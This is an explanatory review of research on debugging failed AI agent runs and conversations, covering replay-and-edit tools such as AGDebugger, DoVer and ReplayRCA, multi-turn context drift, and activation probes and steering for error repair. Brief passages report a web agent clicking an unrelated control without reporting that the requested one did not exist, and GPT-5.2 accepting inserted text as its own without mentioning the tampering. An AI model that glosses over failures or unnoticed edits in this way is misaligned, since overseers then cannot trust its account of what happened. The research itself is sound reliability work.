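*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) introduces AGDebugger, a tool for rewinding agents and rewriting their messages. The researchers used it with Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which an orchestrator plans the work and instructs four other agents, including one that browses the web. AGDebugger saves every agent's state before each message. For the web agent, it saves the page address and scroll position, but not the scripts running on the page or anything stored on the website's servers. It also can't undo actions in the outside world, such as sending an email.

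In the first part of the AGDebugger user study, six people looked for the errors in two failed runs, using the full tool for one and a version without rewinding for the other. Five of the six preferred the full tool, but the group described the errors equally well with both. In the second part, eight other people received a list of known errors and had 30 minutes to make one failed run succeed. One of the two tasks was to find how many at bats the New York Yankee with the most walks in 1977 had that year.

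Only two of the eight participants got the agents to the right answer. Of the 24 edits they all made, 14 added more specific instructions, and the rest simplified an instruction or changed the plan. Both successful participants edited early messages. One told the agents to write code instead of searching the web, and the other told them to sort a table before reading from it. Participants often couldn't tell whether an edit had worked or the agents had happened to behave differently the second time.

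The people looking for errors spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they made their first edit. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that uses AI to search agent transcripts for problems. Docent traced some failures on InterCode, a coding benchmark, to software packages missing from the test environment. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%, according to Transluce, the research organization that built Docent. The fault was visible in the transcripts, but fixing it required changing the environment rather than rewriting a message.

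3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes another example from Transluce's work. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Docent traced the drop to time-outs, so rewording a message would again have been the wrong fix. Time-outs affected 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's.

### Why reading the log isn't enough

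Researchers have tried to automate the search for the faulty step by giving a model the log of a failed run. The standard test is Who&When, a dataset that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs, each labeled with the agent and the step responsible. The labeled step is supposed to be the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The annotators judged this by reading the logs, without running any corrections.

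*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated this test on the Magentic-One runs, and GPT-4o named the labeled step only 6% of the time. In about 14% of cases it named a step that didn't exist. Numbering the steps and adding the annotators' guidelines to the prompt raised its accuracy to 24%.

Ma and colleagues then checked the labels themselves. They reviewed 29 runs on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and other tools, and judged 14 of the labels uncertain, some for more than one reason:

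- In nine runs, the agents had made several attempts with different strategies, each with its own mistake.
- In five, it was unclear which agent was to blame. In one of these, the orchestrator told the web agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the web agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem.
- In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labeled step.

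GPT-5 matched 7% of the uncertain labels and 53% of the clear ones, and GPT-4o matched 24% and 44%. Bad labels explain part of the poor performance, but both models missed about half of the clear cases.

Missing information also explains part of the difficulty. Who&When records what each agent wrote, but not the full input it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs with complete inputs and a working copy of each system. An AI investigator that could look up any step found the one that caused the failure 30.3% of the time, compared with about 17% when it saw only the outputs. Early mistakes were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One, accuracy was 8% for mistakes in the first third of a run and 52% for those in the last third, probably because an early planning mistake becomes visible only much later.

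Chen and colleagues also let the investigator test its guesses. It chose up to three steps, changed the input at each to steer the agent away from the suspected mistake, and reran the system. Accuracy rose only to 33.3%, or about seven more runs out of 220. The investigator saw just the next three steps of each rerun, because longer reruns tend to drift for unrelated reasons, so it could check whether the agent's immediate behaviour improved but not whether the task succeeded. These results also depend on human labels, though the annotators had much more information than those of Who&When.

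*VERSE* (2026), which replayed the traces of coding agents, similarly found that reading logs identified the kind of failure far more reliably than the step where it happened, so finding the step required running the system again.

### Testing a guess by editing

Ma and colleagues' own system, DoVer (short for "do-then-verify"), treats the result of reading a log as a guess and then tests it:

1. A model splits the failed run into *trials*. Each trial begins when the agents make or revise a plan and includes the steps that carry it out.
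2. For each trial, the model names the step and agent that it suspects, and gives a reason.
3. The model turns this into an edit, which either changes the plan or rewrites an instruction from the orchestrator to another agent.
4. The system restores the checkpoint at that step, applies the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times, because the outcome can vary.
5. A model judges whether the agents followed the edit and how much progress they made, measured by up to five milestones taken from a human solution.

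In one GAIA task, the agents had to find an image in NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day archive and follow clues from it to a Chicago architecture firm. The web agent kept scrolling through the archive and missed the right dates. DoVer replaced the instruction with one to search the archive for the first week of August 2015 using two keywords. The agents then found the entry and reached the correct answer, "Holabird".

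An edit confirms the guess if at least two of the three reruns succeed. If fewer succeed, but the agents follow the edit in at least two reruns and gain at least one milestone, the guess is partly confirmed. If they follow the edit but gain no milestone, the guess is refuted. The remaining cases are inconclusive, mostly because the agents didn't carry out the edit. The table gives the results for tasks from GAIA, AssistantBench (another set of web tasks) and GSMPlus, a set of mathematics problems for which Ma and colleagues used a different agent system.

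| Tasks | Edited trials | Reruns that succeeded | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

Ma and colleagues summarize these results by saying that the edits repaired 18% of failures on AssistantBench, 28% on GAIA and 49% on GSMPlus. The 28% applies only to the easiest GAIA tasks. The percentages count reruns of edited trials, not tasks. A failed run on the web tasks contained 2.5 to 4 trials on average, so the share of tasks repaired by at least one edit could be higher. The edits clearly confirmed or refuted 29% to 59% of the guesses, depending on the tasks.

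Editing in the middle of a run worked better than asking for a correction at the end. On the 26 failed GAIA tasks in the mixed set, Ma and colleagues had GPT-4o criticize the final answer, then either had it revise the answer or gave the criticism to the agents for one more round of work. Neither method fixed any of the tasks.

Many of the inconclusive results arose because DoVer can change what the orchestrator asks of another agent, but not that agent's tools. In one run, DoVer told the web agent to jump to the bottom of an article, where the link it needed was, but the agent had no command for that and scrolled down one page. It also couldn't read PDF files, so it returned empty summaries however the orchestrator phrased the request. After Ma and colleagues added a scrolling tool and fixed the PDF handling by hand, DoVer's message edits could solve three tasks that had been inconclusive.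 Some participants in the AGDebugger study ran into the same problem when they told the web agent to visit three websites, because it could perform only one action per instruction.

### From a repair to a cause

A failed run might have succeeded the second time without any edit, because agents choose their words partly at random and websites change. Ma and colleagues repeated each edit three times, which shows how reliably the edited run succeeds but not how often an unedited rerun would. The control is to restore the same checkpoint and replay the agent's original action the same number of times.

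Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, build this control into their score:

causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

They tested 13 models on 62 failed runs in a simulated back office, where agents handled refunds, product recalls and stock. Each model read a failed run and proposed one replacement action, and the original agent then continued five times from there. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, and the weakest raised it by 32.3. No difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

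When Canale and Soulis replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time with no repair. They had selected runs in which the agent usually failed again when restarted from its first irreversible action, so chance mattered even for persistent failures. Luan and colleagues, whom they cite, repaired only 6.9% of another set of failures by rerunning them without guidance. Because the rate varies between settings, neither figure can simply be subtracted from DoVer's 18% to 49%. DoVer had no control of its own, so the share of its successes due to chance is unknown.

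Luck will probably matter more as agents improve. Canale and Soulis also tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, which solved 92% of its tasks on the first attempt. In 210 attempts, they found only three tasks on which it failed repeatedly. When they replayed those failures without a fix, the agent succeeded 60% to 80% of the time.

An edit can also make a failed run succeed by supplying the answer, as the corrected product did in the multiplication example. The prompt used to write DoVer's edits includes the correct answer and an instruction not to reveal it. An edit that follows this instruction may still point the agents towards a source that only someone who knew the answer would have chosen. Withholding the answer from whoever writes the edit and limiting what the edit can contain would address this, and Canale and Soulis did both. They told their models only that the run had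 failed, and their system removed or shortened free text in the replacement action so that a model couldn't use it to give the agent instructions.

A replacement action could still contain the answer, such as the right refund amount. But many of the proposed actions only made the agent read something it had skipped, such as a document or an order. These raised the success rate by 41.1 points, almost as much as the 46.5 points for actions that redid the faulty operation. The two groups covered different failures, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a repair can often work without supplying the answer. Another check would be to give the agent the same information at a step that nobody suspects. If that works equally well, the agent needed the information, and the repair's success is only weak evidence that the suspected step caused the failure.

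The hardest objection is that several different edits can rescue the same run. In one of Canale and Soulis's cases, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and sent an incomplete email. Nine models replaced the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one of five with the original email. Two models instead made the agent look up an order at step 34, and it then succeeded in three of five attempts, compared with none without the change. One model changed a refund at step 42, and the agent then failed all five attempts, though it succeeded in three of five when it repeated its original action.

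Canale and Soulis therefore don't claim that their score identifies root causes. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, a developer can repair the run by making the agent read the policy or by correcting the payment, but only the skipped policy explains the wrong amount. To support a claim about the cause, an investigator should also test edits at other steps and report every step where an edit repairs the run. It also helps to put the suspected mistake into a successful run and check whether the run then fails. The labeled failures in Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor to Who&When, were created this way, according to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026).

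A failed repair can also mislead. If a run contains two independent mistakes, correcting one may change nothing, and DoVer could count a correct guess as refuted. Of the 62 failures in Canale and Soulis's study, five weren't repaired by any of the 13 models, perhaps because one action wasn't enough. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) addresses such interactions with Shapley values, which average a step's effect over different combinations of changes. It tests the method on artificial examples with known causes.

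All these comparisons assume that the replay starts from the same situation. Canale and Soulis could check this exactly, because their simulated office always responds to the same actions in the same way. They re-executed every earlier action and required identical results before making a change. This check is impossible on the live web, where a page may have changed since the first run. For browsing tasks, *CausalFlow* (2026) has a model judge whether the edited run would succeed. That judgment is another prediction from the log, so it can't replace a test.

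*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) avoids the drift of long reruns by testing a single decision. It keeps the run fixed up to that decision, edits only the model's context at that point, and compares several samples of the decision with and without the edit. This gives cleaner evidence about whether the context caused a particular choice, but doesn't show whether a better choice would have made the task succeed.

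### Mistakes that build up in conversations

Ordinary chats can go wrong in a similar way, because each reply becomes part of the context for the next. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) revealed complete instructions piece by piece over several turns. All 15 models did substantially worse than when they received the whole instruction at once. Summarizing this result in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) say the models guessed at missing details and tried to give final answers before they had all the information.

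If a model's earlier replies cause its errors, removing them should help. Huang and colleagues gave models school mathematics problems over several turns, and accuracy partly recovered when they replaced the earlier replies with a short placeholder. They also found that in real chatbot conversations, where users change the subject and ask follow-up questions, one-sentence summaries of earlier replies often worked as well as the full text or better. Removing the replies altogether slightly reduced quality, and deleting the whole history, including the user's messages, reduced it substantially.

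Restarting a conversation therefore helps only if the new conversation keeps the user's requirements. Huang and colleagues cite a system called ERGO that rewrites the user's earlier messages as a single prompt and drops the model's replies. On multi-turn mathematics and coding tasks, this worked better than keeping the full conversation.

Huang and colleagues also measured how often earlier replies visibly harmed later ones. In one conversation, a user asked for code that plotted data with one method and later asked for a different method. The model copied a setting from the old code that was wrong for the new method. An AI judge found problems of this kind in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, or 14.3%. For the 96 replies with the three most common kinds of problem, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had the model answer again. The judge no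 longer found the problem in any of the new answers.

So the content of the earlier replies mattered, not just their length. But some of these errors might also have disappeared if the model had answered again with the original history, just as some agents succeed on a second try. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologized for the unrelated text as if it had written it, which fits the earlier evidence that models rarely mention tampering on their own.

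Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tried to find which replies lowered models' scores. They used Laban and colleagues' method with five models and six kinds of task. When they replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacements as long as the original replies had nearly the same effect as short ones, so shortening the history didn't cause the gain.

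They then selected 237 conversations that had clearly suffered from the piecemeal instructions, and replaced one reply at a time. After each replacement, they replayed the user's later messages and let the model answer them again. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the final result, although most replacements changed nothing. On tasks graded pass or fail, at least one replacement turned a failure into a success in 48.4% of the conversations.

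"Acknowledged" can't supply an answer, so these rescues are better evidence that the original reply did harm than rescues by a corrected message would be. Some could still be due to luck, because Li and colleagues tried about six replacements per conversation and counted the conversation as rescued if any one of them helped. For some of the Qwen3-14B conversations, they also replayed the user's messages without an edit, and the edits improved results more on average than replaying alone. The replays also kept the user's later messages fixed, whereas a real user might have responded differently to the new replies.

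*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the problem to the model misunderstanding what the user wants. The paper adds a second model that rewrites ambiguous messages as explicit instructions before the first one answers, which considerably reduced the loss in performance. The two explanations are compatible. A model may misread an incomplete request, write down its guess, and then treat the guess as settled. A clearer request could prevent the guess, and removing the reply would keep the guess from influencing later ones.

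Removing the wrong reply can delete something the user still needs. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to decide from the text of the conversation whether to keep the model's earlier replies. With it, the model kept over 99% of its full-history performance while using 87% as much text, so the classifier saved some computation but didn't improve the answers. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) adds the option of checking an earlier interpretation, and weighs the effort of checking against the risks of keeping or removing that interpretation. A probe of the model's activations could also trigger such an edit.

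## Repairing errors with the help of internal states

Researchers have used probes to decide when to edit or rerun a conversation. They have also tried to repair errors more directly, either by using the direction a probe has learned as a steering vector or by reading the right answer from the activations and giving it back to the model. Most of these experiments, from 2025 and 2026, used models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

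Any repair can also break answers that were already right. Suppose a model answers correctly a share *a* of the time, and an intervention fixes a share *f* of its wrong answers and damages a share *d* of its right ones. Its accuracy then changes by

Δ = (1 − *a*)*f* − *ad*

A repair method that fixes 30% of a model's errors but spoils 10% of its right answers raises accuracy by 10 percentage points if the model is right half the time, but lowers it by 6 points if the model is right 90% of the time. The more accurate the model already is, the more the method's effect on accuracy depends on leaving right answers alone.

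### What the probes detected

To build the error probe described earlier, Yuan and colleagues had each model solve 100 competition mathematics problems and labeled every solution right or wrong. From the activations *h* at the last token, the probe computes

*p*(error | *h*) = σ(*w* · *h* + *c*)

Here *w* holds the learned weights, *c* is a constant, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns the sum into a probability. On 200 new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B reached an AUROC of 0.95 when applied to complete solutions. Measuring how much five separate solutions agreed scored 0.82. Asking the model how sure it was scored only 0.67, since the model's average confidence rating was 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

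By the end of a wrong solution, the mistake is usually in the text, where a careful reader could also find it. The scores for the first step, 0.787 for the probe and 0.590 for the word-frequency classifier, are therefore more informative. But the classifier's input was only the first step, whereas the activations at that point also reflect the question.

The probe may therefore have partly learned which problems are hard. Yuan and colleagues checked for this by comparing several solutions to the same problem. On the 18 problems that Qwen2.5-3B solved only some of the time, the average error score was 0.48 for its wrong solutions and 0.28 for its right ones. But this check seems to have used whole solutions, so it doesn't show what the probe detects at the first step.

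*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient messages. Physicians judged that 144 of them described a hazard that required action, and the model's replies caught only 65 of those. A probe trained on the physicians' labels separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge but often fails to act on it.

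That conclusion is too strong. The probe detected whether a message was hazardous, not whether the model was about to make a mistake. It already scored 0.96 in the first layer, where the model has done little processing, so much of the signal probably comes from the words of the message. The origin of the messages may also have helped. A physician wrote half of them for the study, and 132 of those 200 were hazards. The other half came from real patient encounters and contained only 12 hazards. A detector that only told the two sources apart would score about 0.83.

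The count also understated how good the model's replies were. A program searched them for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A refined search raised the count of hazards caught from 65 to 105.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, examined whether a probe that detects an error can also predict whether the error will matter. They wrote arithmetic problems that take two to four turns to solve, and replaced the answer in one turn with a wrong one, such as a value ten times too large or in the wrong unit. They tested Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, running one of them both with and without long reasoning. In every case, the best probe detected the planted error with an AUROC above 0.98. But the same probes scored between 0.47 and 0.53 at predicting which errors would turn a right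 final answer into a wrong one.

The planted value was in the text, so detecting it doesn't require access to the model's internal states. A probe scored about 0.91 when Goel and colleagues gave it only the average of the token vectors from before the first layer, so the words and digits alone revealed a good deal. They compared the probe with methods that measure how uncertain the model is about its next words, but not with any method that reads the text and checks the sums. Without long reasoning, none of the models expressed doubt in any of its 258 replies.

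The wrong value is in the text whether or not the model recovers from it, which helps explain the failure scores. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, versions of DeepSeek-R1 answered 55% to 78% of school mathematics problems correctly while a planted error stayed uncorrected in their reasoning. A probe that responds to the error would fire on all of these correct answers. The failure scores also rest on few cases. Without long reasoning, the models in Goel and colleagues' study solved only 23% to 31% of the problems even when there was no planted error, so the planted errors could spoil few answers.

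Developers can sometimes detect errors without a probe. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) used 500 trivia questions to compare probes with a simple measure of confidence, the probability that a model gave to the words of its own answer. In the five models with at least 410 million parameters, confidence detected wrong answers better than the probe did. For Pythia-6.9B, confidence scored 0.761 and the probe scored 0.660. A probe can run before the model writes anything, so it could trigger a search for relevant documents, but its signal at that point was weak, at 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B.

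Ravulapalli and colleagues had more success with a probe that reads a particular answer. In their noun task, they scored each trial by the probe's confidence, and made the score negative if the probe and the model disagreed about the word. Across 16 models, this score detected errors better than the model's own confidence, by 0.079 on average. The probe's confidence alone was no improvement, because it can be high for the right word when the model is about to write a wrong one. Even the signed score wasn't clearly better than entropy, which can be calculated from the model's output probabilities alone.

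### Steering away from errors

If a probe's direction represents error, removing it from the activations might remove the error. Yuan and colleagues tried this by subtracting the part of the activation vector that lies along the direction:

*h*′ = *h* − α(*h* · *ŵ*)*ŵ*

Here *ŵ* is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. With α = 1 this part disappears, and with α above 1 it begins to reverse. For each model, the best of five strengths raised accuracy only slightly, from 53% to 56% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 60% to 64% for the 7-billion-parameter version. The strongest setting, which was best for the larger model, lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6 percentage points.

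They also took problems that the model solved on some attempts but not others, and patched activations from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. The table gives the accuracy after each change, including one that subtracts the error direction.

| Change to the activations | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replace with those from a correct solution | 35% | 33% |
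| Blend in 30% from a correct solution | 52% | 20% |
| Blend in 50% from a correct solution | 0% | 7% |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
| Subtract the error direction, α = 2 | 61% | 47% |

The 14-point gain for the larger model doesn't fit Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that all their interventions fail. However, every percentage in that column is close to a multiple of one fifteenth, so the test may have included only 15 problems, and the gain may amount to two of them, which is too few to show whether subtracting the direction works.

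The patching results are also weak evidence about causes, because transplanted activations may not work properly in their new context. In both models, blending in half of them did far more harm than a full replacement, perhaps because the blended vectors were unlike any state the model normally uses. Patching could therefore fail even if the error signal influenced the reasoning.

Basu and colleagues computed a different direction for Qwen, pointing from hazards the model missed to hazards it caught, and added it at the last token. At a strength of 1, this fixed 5 of the 79 missed hazards and lost 5 of the 65 that the model had caught. A random direction fixed 7 and lost 7. At a strength of 10, the learned direction fixed 19 and lost 4, the best result in the study, but the researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at that strength. At a strength of 5, the learned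 direction had a net gain of 10, while the random one fixed 3 and lost 9, so the learned direction probably had a real effect.

The value of steering to patients is less clear. The damage count covers only the hazards the model had caught and leaves out the 256 harmless messages. Steering that made the model warn everybody would fix missed hazards, but it would also cause many false alarms. Some of the 19 fixes may be only changes of wording. A reply that switched from "contact the patient's healthcare provider" to "call your doctor" would count as a repair, although the advice is the same. Basu and colleagues argue that the narrow search affected steered and unsteered replies equally, but this doesn't rule out such cases.

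Basu and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features, each ideally representing one concept. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards. When they set the top 20 to the levels typical of hazards the model had caught, no replies changed. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But a technical fault could also explain the result, because changing random features had no effect either, and replacing a layer's activations with an approximate reconstruction would normally alter at least some wording.

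Basu and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to the prompt, telling the model to look out for signs of urgency such as drug interactions and suicidal thoughts. They tried this only on Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, and they show the success rate only in a bar chart, without a number. On the same model, suppressing hazard-related concepts fixed 17 of 85 missed hazards but made the model miss 25 of the 47 it had caught. Suppressing random concepts fixed 26 and made it miss 29. The best steering result was on Qwen, where they didn't try the added sentence, so the results don't show whether a better prompt would have beaten it.

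Roy and colleagues took the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers and added it in one layer, just before the answer. They tried six strengths in seven models and report that no wrong answer became right. This is surprising, because even random changes usually fix a few errors, as they did in the medical study. The steering may have had no effect on the answers, or it may have garbled them. Roy and colleagues point out that they changed only one position in one layer at a time, so broader interventions might do better.

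Even a well-aimed push of this kind can't specify the right answer, because the direction for "wrong answer" is the same for every question. In the multiplication example, it might move the model away from 1,766, but it contains no information that the correct product is 1,776. On a trivia question, the model may not have the answer stored anywhere.

*A Single Direction of Truth* provides a counterexample. Changing the activations of Gemma 2 models along one direction altered how often they hallucinated. The paper studied contextual hallucinations, where the model's text departs from the material in its prompt. The prompt already contains the right information, so steering could help by making the model rely on it more. However, a lower hallucination rate doesn't necessarily mean that wrong answers became right, since a model can also avoid mistakes by writing less.

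### Using a probe to decide when to try again

Researchers can also use a probe only to choose which text to keep or rewrite, without changing the activations. Yuan and colleagues had their models write 12 solutions to each problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. For Qwen2.5-3B, this gave an accuracy of 62%, barely more than the 60% for a single greedy solution. Taking the most common answer among the 12 gave 75% and required no access to activations. At least one of the 12 solutions was right for 88% of the problems, so a perfect selector would have reached that accuracy.

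The probe's score of 0.95 comes mostly from comparing solutions to different problems, some of them much harder than others. Those differences in difficulty don't help it choose among solutions to the same problem. The gap in error scores within problems corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.65, if the scores are roughly normally distributed.

Better error detection wouldn't have helped much with revision, because the models could rarely correct a wrong solution when asked. Accuracy fell by 3 points when Yuan and colleagues asked the models to revise every solution, and rose by 1 point when they asked them to revise only the solutions that the researchers knew were wrong.

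Goel and colleagues tried three responses when their probe flagged an error. They told the model to recheck its work, had it rewrite the previous turn, or sampled four versions of the next turn and kept the one with the lowest error score. The table adds up their results for 65 conversations with planted errors, all run with Qwen2.5-3B.

| Response to the probe | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers broken |
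|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to recheck | 0 | 0 |
| Rewrite the previous turn | 21 | 16 |
| Sample four next turns and pick one | 4 | 1 |

Rewriting had the largest effect, but a net gain of five answers could easily be luck. The gain came from errors in units, where rewriting rescued seven answers and broke one. For the other four kinds of error together, it rescued 14 and broke 15. Rewriting did remove many of the planted errors. Across the models tested, the probe fired on 96% to 100% of the corrupted conversations before rewriting and 32% to 39% after.

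Goel and colleagues think this suggests that the direction their probe reads may not cause the wrong answers. A simpler explanation is that there was little to repair. The planted errors had lowered accuracy by only 4 to 8 percentage points, and five answers out of 65 are about 8 points. Most of the remaining failures were problems the model couldn't solve anyway. Picking among four versions was safer, and on Llama 3.1 8B it fixed four answers and broke none, but it took roughly ten times as much computation.

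Sun and colleagues asked for a much smaller revision. They trained a detector on three-digit additions, then applied it to school word problems that need only addition. Gemma 2 2B solved these problems by writing an equation for each step. When the detector flagged a step, they added a remark such as "That step looks suspicious" and repeated the equation up to the equals sign, so the model had to redo only that sum.

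The probe flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. When Gemma redid them with the best wording, it corrected 21 of the wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 right ones unchanged. Stronger wording corrected only 9% and broke one right step. Because redoing right steps rarely broke them, a developer might get much the same benefit by having Gemma redo every step, and the probe would then only save computing time.

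The flag sent to the model also left out a useful detail, the first digit of the *correct* sum. Other probes in the same study could read that digit more than 90% of the time, on a set of additions that the model got wrong about half the time. Sun and colleagues checked whether these probes were just doing the addition themselves. In an early layer, probes could already read the digits of both numbers, most of them almost perfectly, but probes for the sum worked well only in much later layers, so the model's own processing must have contributed something. The researchers suspect that the probes were refining a partial, noisy result rather than reading a finished one.

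Triggering a revision also helped in two other studies. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) tested models that count objects in images. Using a probe to trigger self-correction raised accuracy on all four sets of images, by up to 16.24 percentage points, whereas using the entropy of the model's output lowered accuracy on two of them. In *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), the model revised a reasoning step whenever a confidence score fell below 0.5. Results varied by task but improved overall. The prompt didn't explicitly tell the model to correct an error, because such instructions can lead a model to change its answer just to comply. Counting objects and revising a single step are, like the additions, short tasks with a clear point at which to try again, which may be why they went better than revising a whole mathematical solution.

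### Supplying the answer that the probe reads

Ravulapalli and colleagues went further and used the word that the probe had read as the target of the repair. Whenever the probe and the model disagreed, they steered the activations at the end of the question:

*h*′ = *h* + α‖*h*‖ unit(μ_probe − μ_output)

Here μ_probe is the average activation vector for the word the probe reads, and μ_output is the average for the word the model was about to write. The function "unit" scales their difference to length 1, and ‖*h*‖ is the length of the original vector. With α = 0.5, the push is half as long as the original vector. Nobody supplies the correct word at this stage, although training the probe required correct answers.

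The steering raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 16.8 percentage points on average. Pythia-1.4B improved from 32% to 75%. The steering fixed between 10% and 67% of the errors, depending on the model, while a random push of the same size fixed 2% to 18%.

Steering also damaged between 3% and 36% of the right answers, when the probe had misread them. The worst case was Qwen2.5-1.5B, where steering fixed 31% of the errors and damaged 36% of the right answers. The model's accuracy still rose by 9.5 points, because it had been right only 32% of the time before steering. By the formula at the start of this section, the same rates would lower accuracy by about 23 points for a model that was right 80% of the time.

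In a separate experiment with six models, Ravulapalli and colleagues put the same information into the text by writing the noun and the word that the probe had read into the prompt, just before the question. Accuracy rose by 20.5 points on average. A wrong word in the same format lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, so the gain came from the content and not from the extra line. All six models were also in the steering experiment. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

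| Model | Steering towards the word | Writing the word into the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | +43.0 | +24.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | +37.0 | +40.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +27.3 | +12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.2 | +10.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | +4.0 | +40.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | +2.0 | −5.3 |
| Average | +20.8 | +20.5 |

The two methods did equally well on average on the models tested with both, but the comparison isn't strict because the tests differed. The steering test used six pairs of words followed by 256 tokens of code-like filler, while the prompt test used eight pairs and 64 random tokens. The text repair lowered the accuracy of OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which was right 94% of the time without help. Intervening only when the probe and the model disagreed reduced this loss but didn't eliminate it.

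DeepSeek-Coder shows the largest difference. Steering it failed mainly because the chosen layer had little control over the output. Even when the researchers steered towards the word they knew to be right, they fixed only 18% of its errors. Text repairs may have an advantage here because a word in the prompt passes through every layer, so nobody has to find the right place to intervene.

But the 40.7-point gain doesn't fit the study's other results. In the main test, with the same numbers of pairs and filler tokens, the probe found the right word for only 14% of DeepSeek-Coder's errors, yet the text repair had to fix more than half of them to gain 40.7 points. For Pythia-6.9B, the probe found the right word for 34% of the errors, and the repair again had to fix more than half. The repair used probes at different layers, which might explain part of the difference. Ravulapalli and colleagues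 didn't keep records of the individual trials in the prompt experiment, so someone would have to repeat it to find out.

Several features of the noun task help explain why steering worked here when general error directions achieved so little:

- **The target was specific.** The direction changed with each trial and pointed to a particular word, not just away from mistakes.
- **The prompt contained the answer.** The model had to find the right word in a list, so it didn't need to know a fact or solve a problem.
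- **The answer was a single token.** The model wrote it immediately after the push. A mathematical solution continues for many more tokens, any of which can go wrong.
- **The researchers tuned the layer for each model.** When they instead used a fixed layer on four small models outside the Pythia family, steering fixed at most 19% of the errors. Even the known right word fixed no more than 38%.

A direction that is good for reading a model's internal states may be poor for steering it. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) studied how models decide whether to call a tool. In most errors, the activations correctly represented whether a tool was necessary, but the model took the wrong action. The direction that represented necessity was almost perpendicular to the one that represented whether the model would call the tool, so steering along the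 first would hardly move the activations along the second.

The success in the noun task doesn't prove that the models went wrong by failing to use a word they had stored. Steering towards the known right word fixed at least 88% of the errors in six of the eight models, probably including many for which the probe couldn't read that word. A strong enough push can apparently make a model write a word whether or not the activations already contained it. The probe is evidence that the information was there, and steering shows that this point in the network can control the output, but neither shows what prevented the model from using the information by itself. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested one explanation, that the output becomes less sensitive to the relevant direction when the model makes a mistake, and found that it doesn't.

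The method is limited by the quality of the probe. Even perfect steering would only replace the model's answer with the probe's whenever they disagreed, which a developer could do directly. The probe also did little better than guessing when a later line in the prompt changed one of the pairs, and facts change often in conversations and agents' work. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, cites evidence that changes like those from fine-tuning make an existing probe out of date, while changes like those from storing the weights less precisely do not. Finally, the noun task has a fixed list of 25 possible answers, but a developer who replays a failed agent usually has no such list to train a probe on.

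## Whether internal readings explain behaviour better than the transcript

Reading a model's activations may help explain an error even when it doesn't help repair it. The activations might show what the model was responding to, which someone with only the transcript has to guess. This advantage is hard to measure because the true cause of a model's behaviour is usually unknown, so there is nothing to check explanations against. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested whether internal readings help a reader predict the effects of prompt edits.

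### Finding causes with prompt edits

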